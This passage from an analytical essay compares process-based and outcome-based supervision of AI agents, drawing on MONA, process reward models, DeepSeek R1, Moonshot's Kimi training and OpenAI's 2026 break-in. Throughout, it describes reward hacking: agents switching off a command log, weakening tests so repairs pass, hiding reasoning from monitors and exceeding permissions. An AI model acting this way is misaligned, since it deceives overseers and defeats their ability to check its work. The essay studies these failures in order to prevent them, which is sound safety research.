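| Imitation, then whole solutions that an outcome-trained reward model preferred | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Training the model to imitate people's written solutions barely improved its answers, but it made faulty reasoning much less common. It also needed far more labelling, because a written solution is hundreds of tokens long and a final answer is only one to four. The reasoning error rates are rough because raters often disagreed. For example, the 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

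The model that learned from single steps gives a first hint of how much the strict rule might reduce capability, because its training treated each step as a separate episode. When allowed only one answer per problem, it was wrong 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the model that learned from whole solutions and 35.0% for a model that started from imitation and then learned directly from right answers. A loss of about three points at most would be small, but results had already influenced the PRM's grades.

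Uesato and colleagues point out that mathematics is also a favourable case, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other fields, behaviour that people would object to may help produce a highly rated result, so a developer who stops rewarding it could lose more capability.

Lightman and colleagues used many more labels and found a clearer advantage for step-level grading. Their process-trained reward model chose correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 problems from a difficult mathematics benchmark. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. They concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. OpenAI limited this claim to mathematics in its announcement and acknowledged that nobody knew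 how far it would extend.

The number of labels probably explains why the earlier study found so little difference in the answers. Lightman and colleagues found that a small amount of step labelling did about as well as a large amount of answer checking, and that more step labelling did better. They had trained their two large reward models on different sets of solutions, so they repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical sets, and step labels again did better.

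But the labellers knew the correct final answer to every problem, which an overseer of open-ended work would not. The researchers also improved only the PRM, not the model that wrote the solutions. A PRM that is good at choosing among finished solutions may still be a poor source of reward, because training will push a model towards solutions that the PRM wrongly scores highly.

### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

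The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) while developing its R1 reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since models may label steps poorly and people can't label enough of them. Finally, the paper says that using a PRM to supply the reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining the PRM takes more computing power and complicates training. PRMs were still good at ranking finished answers, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit did not justify the computation.

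DeepSeek instead relied on automatic checks of the final answer. R1-Zero, a version that learned without human-written solutions, solved 77.9% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition.

In this training, the models also learned to check their work, abandon failed approaches and start again. Guo and colleagues think that imitating human solutions can limit a model, because people usually leave such reflection out of what they write down. Step labels could also limit a model. Under the labelling rule that Uesato and colleagues used, every step after the first major mistake counts as incorrect, even if the model later corrects the mistake. A PRM trained on those labels might discourage self-correction. Labellers could follow a better rule, but they would first have to agree on how to grade a wrong step that leads to a useful discovery.

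DeepSeek's experience is weaker evidence than its influence might suggest. Guo and colleagues report no measurements from the abandoned PRM runs, and they say their failures don't prove the method can't work. Their claim that hacking is inevitable also looks too strong, since Rahman and colleagues later closed the loopholes in their PRM's reward and trained a model that was better at math than one trained with outcome rewards. Guo and colleagues limit their argument to tasks where answers can be checked reliably. For tasks such as writing, where a learned model would have to supply the reward, they used human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

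### Does a model need step grades to learn?

One might expect outcome rewards to become hopeless on long tasks, since a single number has to train everything the agent did. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that this is too pessimistic. They suppose that each of the H steps in a task has a true reward r*, but that the data record only the total:

R = r*(s₁, a₁) + r*(s₂, a₂) + … + r*(s_H, a_H).

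A learner can search for a reward function whose step values add up to the recorded totals across many attempts. It can then train on those values as if an overseer had supplied them. Apart from a constant factor, the resulting error in estimating how well a new policy performs is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) ÷ N),

where N is the number of recorded attempts, K is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any particular step more often than the recorded attempts did.

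C compares single steps. Suppose an agent makes ten unrelated choices between left and right. It chose at random in the recorded attempts, and its new policy is to always go left. It now goes left at each step twice as often as it did in the data, so C is 2. But it produces the sequence of ten lefts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often. Researchers had thought that learning from outcomes depended on the ratio for whole sequences, which grows exponentially with the length of the task.

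Long tasks can still require many attempts. If C stays the same, N must grow with the cube of H to hold the bound constant, so a task ten times as long could need a thousand times as many attempts in the worst case.

Jia and colleagues infer that any advantage of step grades in practice probably comes from shortcomings in current algorithms. This removes one reason to expect the gains from process-based supervision to always outweigh its drawbacks. But the proof assumes that the result, R, is exactly the sum of the true step rewards, so it covers only cases where R measures what the designers want. If an agent can raise R by switching off its command log, the same procedure will identify and reward the step that raised R.

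Very small models seem to benefit from step grades. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that were much too long.

| Reward | Correct answers | Logically sound reasoning |
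|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

Rewarding steps alone gave the most accurate model, ten points ahead of rewarding answers alone. According to the abstract, this model also reasoned more soundly, but the paper's figures on reasoning, which come from only 45 questions, suggest the opposite. The steps-only model wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves, and giving the answer a tenth of the weight mostly fixed this. Giving steps a tenth of the weight produced a model that scored 49.3%, worse than rewarding answers alone, so a developer couldn't assume that a little step grading always helps.

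The experiment doesn't measure how much capability is lost under the strict rule. The share of correct steps is one number for the whole solution, so GRPO gives early steps credit for later ones. The method also requires a worked solution to every training problem, and a developer who has those solutions hardly needs an overseer's forecast.

Step grades are becoming easier to produce, however. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge solutions written by other models. The judge reasons in writing, marks each step as right or wrong, and then decides whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on this final decision. Training on 3,200 solutions raised one 4-billion-parameter judge's score for locating the first faulty step in a mathematical solution from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A larger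 PRM trained on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* scored 56.5.

The explanation is that checking steps helps a judge reach the right verdict, so rewarding right verdicts strengthens the habit of checking. Fan and colleagues prove that the judge's reasoning must contain at least

U − E − L

bits of information about which steps are correct. U is the uncertainty about the verdict before the judge starts to reason. E is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate. L is the uncertainty about the result that would remain even if the judge knew exactly which steps were correct. To take invented numbers, let U be 1 bit and let the judge be wrong 10% of the time, which makes E about 0.47. If the steps nearly settle the result, as in mathematics, L might be 0.1 and the guaranteed information is 0.43 bits. If L is 0.5, the guarantee shrinks to 0.03 bits.

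Agent tasks resemble the case with the larger L. An agent often fails because it skipped a necessary action or stopped looking for evidence too soon, and in those cases no visible step is clearly wrong. On a benchmark of such tasks, the same training improved three judges by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, and the best of them found the first faulty step 49.1% of the time.

Even a more accurate judge of this kind would be risky to use for strict process-based supervision, because it has learned from results and could pass their influence on to the agent.

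### Long agent tasks

Agents now attempt much longer tasks than the ones in these experiments, and this has revived interest in step-level grading. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, explains that one reward at the end becomes a sparser and noisier guide to each step as a task gets longer. The survey describes process-level supervision and credit assignment as the field's central technical problem.

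One solution, from *ProCredit* (2026), is to run a task's acceptance checks on intermediate states during training. In the tax repair, this would mean running the test suite after every edit and crediting the edit that made another test pass. The gain came from crediting progress to the turn where it happened. Adding the same progress to the whole attempt's score did not help, and giving early turns less credit made the agent worse.

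In *SWE-MILE* (2026), which concerns software agents, step credit is a correction to the outcome reward:

advantage of a step = advantage of the whole attempt + process credit for the step.

*AttnSR* (2026) also describes a method that keeps the outcome reward and adds rewards for intermediate steps. These designs suggest that step-level grading can be worth the overhead on long tasks. But they all include measured results in the reward, so they don't show how much capability is lost under the strict rule, which excludes those results. They could also still reward an agent for switching off its command log.

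There is little evidence on the longest tasks, even for ordinary step-level grading. According to *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), researchers had not tested earlier process-reward methods for search agents on questions that take dozens of searches to answer, where crediting individual steps should matter most. In one of those methods, a critic that knows the correct answer grades each turn after the whole search has ended, which the strict rule would forbid.

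### Byrnes's case that the strict rule is expensive

Byrnes expects the strict rule to greatly reduce what highly capable systems can do, possibly so much that they could do nothing significant. Since the agent is indifferent to whether the project succeeds, the auditor has to provide all the direction, and Byrnes thinks there are three things an auditor can't provide.

One difficulty is that an auditor lacks the context that builds up during a project. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to email a bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory tempers its steel at. To tell whether the question is vital or pointless, an auditor would have to learn a lot about metallurgy, aerospace engineering and the current state of the design. Byrnes adds that the auditor must be able to pick out the one proposal that advances the project from perhaps a million that look much the same,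 not just approve sensible ones. He expects such a project to go worse than if the auditor had run it, unless each audit repeats much of the work done so far.

An invented example shows how much the agent's starting point matters. Suppose an auditor approves every useful proposal and 1% of the useless ones. If one proposal in 1,000 is useful, the auditor approves about ten useless ones for each useful one, so an approved proposal has only a 1 in 11 chance of being useful. If one in ten is useful, the chance is 92%. An agent that has already learned from human text how engineers work will make far more useful proposals than one that starts from nothing, so its auditor can be less discerning. Byrnes, whose argument assumes systems that learn differently, thought process-based supervision might not reduce capability at all, or might even increase it, for the systems that existed when he wrote,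 because they were not very good at figuring things out. That reason applies less to agents that can work alone for hours.

Byrnes's next concern is that an auditor can't tell what the agent needs to find out. The request for a $225 laser safety standard, used earlier to show how an agent might mislead its auditors, is also a problem for capability. A good engineer buys a document because it will settle a doubt. The auditor has to guess at the agent's doubts, but the agent knows the project better, and the auditor may have more time and experience to bring to this step. Training will therefore favour requests that look useful for an agent in that position. An agent confused about something the auditor finds obvious would learn not to ask.

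Finally, an auditor can't approve a good move on its merits if no person understands the reasons for it. Byrnes's example is move 37 by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators thought no expert would choose, and some thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. It had learned partly by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. An overseer relying on human knowledge of Go would have graded the move poorly, and a program trained on those grades would have learned not to play it.

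Move 37 shows that the loss of capability is real, but nobody needs the strict rule in Go, because a computer can score a game exactly and a program that can only place stones can't tamper with the score. Uesato and colleagues give a more practical example, chip layout. Outcome feedback can improve a layout using measurements of its area and power consumption, whereas a process-based overseer would need detailed expert knowledge of chip design. As in Go, though, the results are fairly easy to measure.

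Byrnes admits to worrying that his objections have good answers he didn't look hard enough for.

### How much can a better overseer help?

The MONA paper predicts that judging a plan will be easier than making one, and results in mathematics support this. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the model writing them solved only a few per cent of the time. This is close to the selection among similar candidates that Byrnes demands. But a mathematical solution contains almost everything needed to check it, unlike an email to a bolt supplier. Fan and colleagues' modest scores on agent tasks suggest that judging becomes much harder when the evidence lies outside the step, although a larger judge might do better.

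MONA's developers also have a theorem on their side.

The MONA paper proves that a MONA agent can do at least as well as an expert, whereas Byrnes predicts that it would do worse than its own auditor. The proof assumes an accurate forecast of how the expert would fare, which an auditor who lacks the project's context couldn't make. The disagreement is therefore about how accurate an overseer's forecasts can be, and the proof doesn't settle that.

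People can get help with those forecasts. Uesato and colleagues accept that process-based methods will need better human understanding to be competitive in general, and suggest training overseers, consulting experts and building tools. They also mention amplification, in which AI assistants help a person work through the parts of a hard question, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Byrnes agrees that thorough, AI-assisted audits would reduce the problem of moves nobody understands, but doubts that they would eliminate it. An agent could also brief its auditor on the project so far, but it could use the briefing to oversell its proposal.

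How much work this help requires depends mostly on how long an audit takes. Suppose a project consists of 200 steps that each take an hour, and people audit one in 50. If an audit takes an hour, the four audits add 2% to the working time. If the auditor has to redo all the work up to the audited step, four audits at random points take about 400 hours, twice as long as the project itself. Developers would need these audits only during training, so even slow ones might be practical for a system with millions of users.

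### When a lower score means better work

Capability loss means a loss of real performance, and a drop in measured reward can be a poor guide to it. In MONA's coding task, the agent that learned from outcomes scored higher on its own tests but lower on the hidden ones. In the tax repair example, suppose that 95% of repairs pass under outcome rewards and 85% pass under the strict rule, so the strict rule seems to lower performance by ten points. If a fifth of the passing repairs under outcome rewards pass only because the agent first weakened the tests, then 76% of all repairs under outcome rewards are sound. The strict rule therefore produces the better agent if it prevents this weakening and the other passing repairs are sound.

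Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where developers have a reliable and complete measure of success, and process-based feedback otherwise. For much the same reason, DeepSeek's researchers held back from large-scale reinforcement learning on writing, which lacks such a measure. But developers without a good measure of results may also lack a good overseer. The best learned overseer in Heath's gridworld produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, though in a very short training run.

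### Which tasks would pay the most?

Step-level grading probably reduces capability only slightly, or even increases it, when a grader can check steps reliably, as in mathematics or in software with tests that can run partway through a job. Developers still have to pay for the grades and keep fixing loopholes in the grading.

The strict rule probably sacrifices little capability when a person can judge each step with little background. Single chatbot replies meet this condition, and developers already train on them in much this way. Routine repairs like the one to the sales tax also meet it, because a maintainer can read a proposed change and see whether it makes sense before any test runs. The loss may also be small for advice and other work whose results nobody measures well, since outcome rewards help less there.

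Process-based supervision probably reduces capability a lot when progress depends on discoveries that no overseer would recognise in advance and a machine can measure the result exactly, as in board games and chip layout. It could also reduce capability a lot in long engineering projects if auditors can't keep up with the design.

We don't know how much capability process-based supervision would make agents lose when they spend hours or days on software or research. An overseer can follow some of their steps easily and others hardly at all, and much of their competence comes from human text, which Byrnes's argument largely sets aside. The corrigibility test proposed earlier could also measure this loss. It compares two copies of an agent that receive identical step grades but differ in whether later rewards count towards earlier steps. Experts would have to judge the finished work without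 knowing which copy produced it, because the training reward would favour the copy that had learned to exploit that reward.

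## Would developers keep using it under competitive pressure?

As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, an agent trained under the strict rule will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained on results. In return, the rule reduces misconduct that the developer may be unable to observe. Rivals and customers can see the lower score but not the misconduct the rule prevents, so even a developer who believes in the rule may struggle to keep it.

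### Ought's forecast

In 2022, Ought argued that supervising process and supervising outcomes are both attractors, meaning that a developer who has built a system in either way tends to stay with it. Developers are drawn towards outcomes because, when they take a system made of understandable parts and adjust every part to raise one overall measure of success, the measure almost always improves. The parts then drift from their original jobs until nobody can interpret them separately. In the tax repair, one model might look up the tax rule and another might edit the code. If the developer trains both on whether the tests pass, the first model may learn to send the second any text that helps the tests pass, even if the text doesn't state the rule.

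A process-based system might protect itself from this drift. Ought imagines that any proposed change to a part comes with reasons, which an evaluator elsewhere in the system checks. The evaluator would reject a change that improves the overall score but leaves the part without a clear role. Ought concedes that process-based systems look like a much narrower attractor than outcome-based ones. The check protects only individual systems, and it assumes a fairly sharp distinction between parts that have a clear role and parts that don't.

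One reader asked Ought why anyone maintaining such a system would install the evaluator when real deployments always create strong pressure to optimise for the final metric. This is a good objection, because whoever can install the evaluator can also retrain or remove it.

The same reader thought modular systems might win on cost instead. A company building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into motor commands, or it could connect a general vision network to a general action network. The general networks are probably cheaper because many products can share their training cost, at least while training costs more than running the system. Another reply noted that maintainers have their own reasons to care about process, since a system tuned only to a metric may fail in conditions its training didn't cover.

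Large language models have since weakened the cost argument. Thousands of products can share one general-purpose model, which spreads the training cost without dividing the system into parts that people understand. The reader had partly anticipated this by asking whether a fine-tuned copy of a large model is as safe as a process-based system or only as safe as an outcome-based one.

### What developers train on

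Ought considered the contest between process-based and outcome-based training open, but it noted that end-to-end training had already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. It also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process. Published accounts since then mostly fit that pattern. DeepSeek dropped process reward models from R1, and Moonshot AI has described a series of models that learn mainly from outcomes.

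Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes an agent that searches for information over many steps. If an attempt of T steps ends correctly and earns the outcome reward r, step i receives

r × γᵀ⁻ⁱ,

where γ is between 0 and 1. This favours shorter searches, because early steps earn more when the answer comes sooner. But every step still gets credit for the final answer, which the strict rule forbids. If γ were 0.98, the first step of a 50-step search would receive 37% of the reward.

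*Kimi K2* (2025) combines RLVR with a rubric that the model uses to grade its own work, which extends training to open-ended tasks. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot checked results by rule wherever it could, including on agent tasks, and used language models to grade responses to general requests. It also added these graders on top of verified results for coding and search agents, with several alternative rubrics to make any one of them harder to exploit. The graders assess fine-grained qualities, such as whether an answer is relevant and suitably detailed. But the training algorithm still applies one reward for the whole attempt to every token, much as GRPO does.

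Kimi K2.5 can also split a job among several helper agents. Moonshot trained the coordinating agent on

λ₁ × (reward for starting helpers) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (reward for the final result).

Without the first term, the coordinator tended to work alone. With only the first and last terms, it could earn reward by starting helpers that had nothing useful to do, so Moonshot added the middle one. It then reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, until only the final result counted. This temporary use of rewards for intermediate behaviour is roughly what one would expect if developers are drawn more strongly to rewarding outcomes.

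Developers may also keep systems modular for ordinary engineering reasons. Moonshot froze the helpers and trained only the coordinator, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which helpers worked well. This separation might not last, since a better algorithm for assigning credit would remove the reason for it.

Attempts are also getting longer. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on agent tasks of up to a million tokens, in sandboxes that keep their state. A reward for the final result can then reinforce far more actions than it could in a short mathematics problem.

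Even researchers who favour step scores often give priority to protecting the outcome check, as Agrawal and colleagues do, so they may not be working towards the strict rule.

Moonshot's reports can't show what its competitors do, and some training at other companies comes closer to the strict rule. Developers usually train chatbots on one reply at a time, and Anthropic gave no reward for finishing the task in the environments that tempted Claude Mythos Preview to exceed its permissions. So a developer can use something like the rule where it gives up little by doing so or where a particular danger justifies it, and train on results in other cases.

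### When MONA's developers would use it

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of early 2025, because those systems were too weak and the stakes of their uses too low to justify the possible loss of performance. They recommended better monitoring and detection of reward hacking first. They published the method early so that researchers could study its trade-offs before anyone needed it.

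According to the MONA paper, MONA might become necessary, though not sufficient, when developers can no longer detect or repair important kinds of reward hacking. The paper says developers should presume this has happened once models look capable of self-replication, which means copying themselves and running without permission. Agents might also prevent repairs by spreading too widely or actively resisting.

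A developer might need process-based supervision sooner to protect one especially important safety property, if it could not tolerate even rare disguised failures and did not trust its monitor to catch them all. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They therefore advise any developer that includes a monitor's score in the reward not to let later rewards reinforce earlier steps across the whole task, unless the developer can tolerate hidden reasoning.

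Some of the reasons for waiting have since weakened. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's risk framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A model that capable is strong enough to matter. Monitoring may still work, since OpenAI's expanded system raised alarms when the company replayed the July break-in. But the advice about monitors doesn't depend on superhuman ability, because the loan experiment produced the problem with a small model from 2024.

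A developer that turns to MONA only after monitoring fails will have to learn to use it on its most dangerous models. Lindner told Filan that collecting approval is expensive and probably outweighs any computing saved by not passing rewards back through the task. He also said that in some experiments MONA needed less data, because agents found good first steps more easily and explored from there. Developers would need to know which effect is larger for real agents before they could budget for a switch.

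### How the rule could wear away

A developer could move away from process-based supervision without announcing it, by lengthening the training horizon, letting each step contain more work, or using past results to improve the overseer's forecasts. Each change would probably raise scores and could be sensible.

The command-log example shows how such changes add up. The sceptical overseer graded switching off the log 0.2 lower than leaving it on, but switching it off raised the expected final reward by 0.3. A positive number in the table means training favours switching off the log.

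| Version of the training | Advantage of switching off the log |
|---|---|
| The strict rule | −0.2 |
| Results make up a fifth of the approval | −0.1 |
| Results make up half of the approval | +0.05 |
| A single step covers both the log and the tests | +0.1 |
| The horizon reaches the test run, so the final reward trains the choice directly | +0.3 |

Basing a fifth of the approval on results halves the pressure to keep the log on but doesn't reverse it, so a safety test afterwards would find nothing wrong. That result could help justify the next change. Even once the pressure favours switching the log off, the behaviour would become more common only slowly at first. If the agent had been switching off the log in 10% of attempts and now did so in 12%, a test of 100 attempts would probably miss the difference, because the measured rate varies by about three percentage points by chance.

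The agent would seem to be improving, even though the share of sound repairs would stay at 60%. It passes review in 63% of attempts when it switches off the log a tenth of the time, and it would pass in 90% if it always switched it off. A developer comparing versions by the measured reward would see a gain of 27 points and have no obvious reason to undo the change.

Some requests for a longer horizon will be justified. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, pointed out that human experts sometimes can't see why an AI's opening move is good until they have played about ten moves ahead, in a game of perhaps 200. A horizon of ten moves might recover much of what an overseer misses. MONA's developers sensibly advise using the longest step that is still safe, but a developer following this advice has to estimate the danger when a higher estimate would mean lower scores.

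A company could also keep promising process-based supervision while training on the sum of the step scores, and many of its own engineers might not notice the difference. Lindner said that the term "process supervision" had already drifted from the strict sense to the looser one, and he half-jokingly predicted that "MONA" would drift too within about two years.

### Has trouble prompted a switch?

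Ought predicted that trouble with early advanced AI would make the advantages of supervising process clear. It expected that people would then probably switch to process supervision for the most important and high-stakes uses, but only if developers were by then good enough at process-based methods to make them a realistic option.

The July 2026 break-in partly tested the prediction. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the incident caught OpenAI officials unawares and that the company slowed model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained at a smaller scale and looked for more evidence of alignment. It also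 isolated untrusted code more strictly and monitored more of the models' tool use.

Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that OpenAI was also improving rewards for safe behaviour and working to reduce reward hacking, deception and attempts to exploit weak oversight. These changes affect what earns reward but not how far back a reward applies, so they do not amount to adopting the strict rule.

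MONA's developers recommended a similar response, more monitoring and repaired rewards, for the systems of early 2025. The incident doesn't refute Ought's argument, whose condition was probably not met. By mid-2025 MONA's developers had not yet produced the realistic demonstrations they wanted, so a company in a crisis a year later would have had little to copy. But the incident suggests that trouble alone won't make a company switch methods when it has more familiar remedies.

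It also gives some idea of how much expense and delay a leading developer will accept. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds computing equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). Outlook Business quotes Mia Glaese of OpenAI as saying the company was committed to higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development". Still, monitoring and isolation leave a model's abilities intact, and a company can buy more computers to make up for the overhead. Under process-based supervision, a model may lose strategies that its overseer never learned to recognise, and a company can't so easily make up for that with money. OpenAI's willingness to pay for monitoring is therefore only weak evidence that it would accept a less capable model.

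### What could hold the rule in place?

Ought expected process-based methods to have a natural advantage on tasks whose results arrive too late or never, such as forecasts over several decades, public policy and research on AI alignment. Outcome-based methods can't outscore them when there is no outcome to measure. Developers must then rely on judgement, but they don't have to judge each step separately. They can ask a language model to judge the finished report and use that verdict to reward every step that led to it. Kimi K2.5's graders show how readily developers can extend rewards to open-ended work in this way.

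Stated priorities could help more if they openly conflict with outcome rewards. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that says its models must fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal, which covers technology in education, reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The rule concerns behaviour and leaves the training method open, but it is hard to teach with a reward given only for success.

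Suppose a task is impossible by legitimate means, and one attempt in a group of eight succeeds by breaking the rules while the other seven fail honestly. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, GRPO gives the successful attempt an advantage of

(1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331 ≈ +2.6

and each honest failure about −0.4. Partial credit for honesty doesn't help here. If each honest failure earned 0.5, the average and the spread of the rewards would both change, and the advantages would come out exactly the same. The sign changes only if an honest failure earns more than an undetected violation, but if failing paid better than succeeding in general, the agent would learn to give up on hard tasks it could have done.

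An overseer who judges each step can grade stopping highly when the legitimate options have run out and poorly when they haven't, and under the strict rule no later success can outweigh a low grade for breaking in. The problem is practical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the topics it examines to understand the break-in. A developer that is serious about letting models fail may therefore find that step-level judgement solves a problem it already has, which is a stronger reason to keep it than concern about future systems.

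Developers would have more reason to keep using process-based supervision if they were liable for the damage their agents do. But liability usually encourages developers to choose the cheapest way to prevent damage, which might be a better sandbox instead. It is also least effective against undetected misconduct, the most important kind of failure here, because nobody can sue over it.

Outside audits could slow the gradual changes described above, because part of the strict rule is easy to check. An auditor could take a finished attempt, change the reward for its last step, and recalculate the training update for its first step, which should stay the same under the strict rule. This test would also catch accidental leaks, which are a real possibility in companies that have graded private reasoning by mistake. It would be harder to tell whether past results had influenced the overseer's forecasts,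 and the auditor would need to know how the developer had trained and selected the overseer. A record of every change to step length would also help, since a longer step can pass the recalculation test and still offer less protection.

Ought thought that future norms and laws, perhaps like existing rules on algorithmic transparency, might favour process-based systems. The European Union's AI Act already requires most developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained each model and what they designed it to optimise for, and to give regulators this documentation on request. This requirement doesn't dictate which reward a developer uses, but a regulator who compared the documents for successive models could notice the developer rewarding models over longer horizons, even if no single document describes this as a change of policy.

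A binding limit shared by competitors would do more, because a developer that gives up capability to follow the strict rule loses little ground if its rivals follow it too. Such a limit would have to specify the longest permitted step, the horizon and the sources of approval. If it required only "process-based supervision", a developer could comply by adding step scores to the outcome reward, and its agent would still learn to switch off the log.
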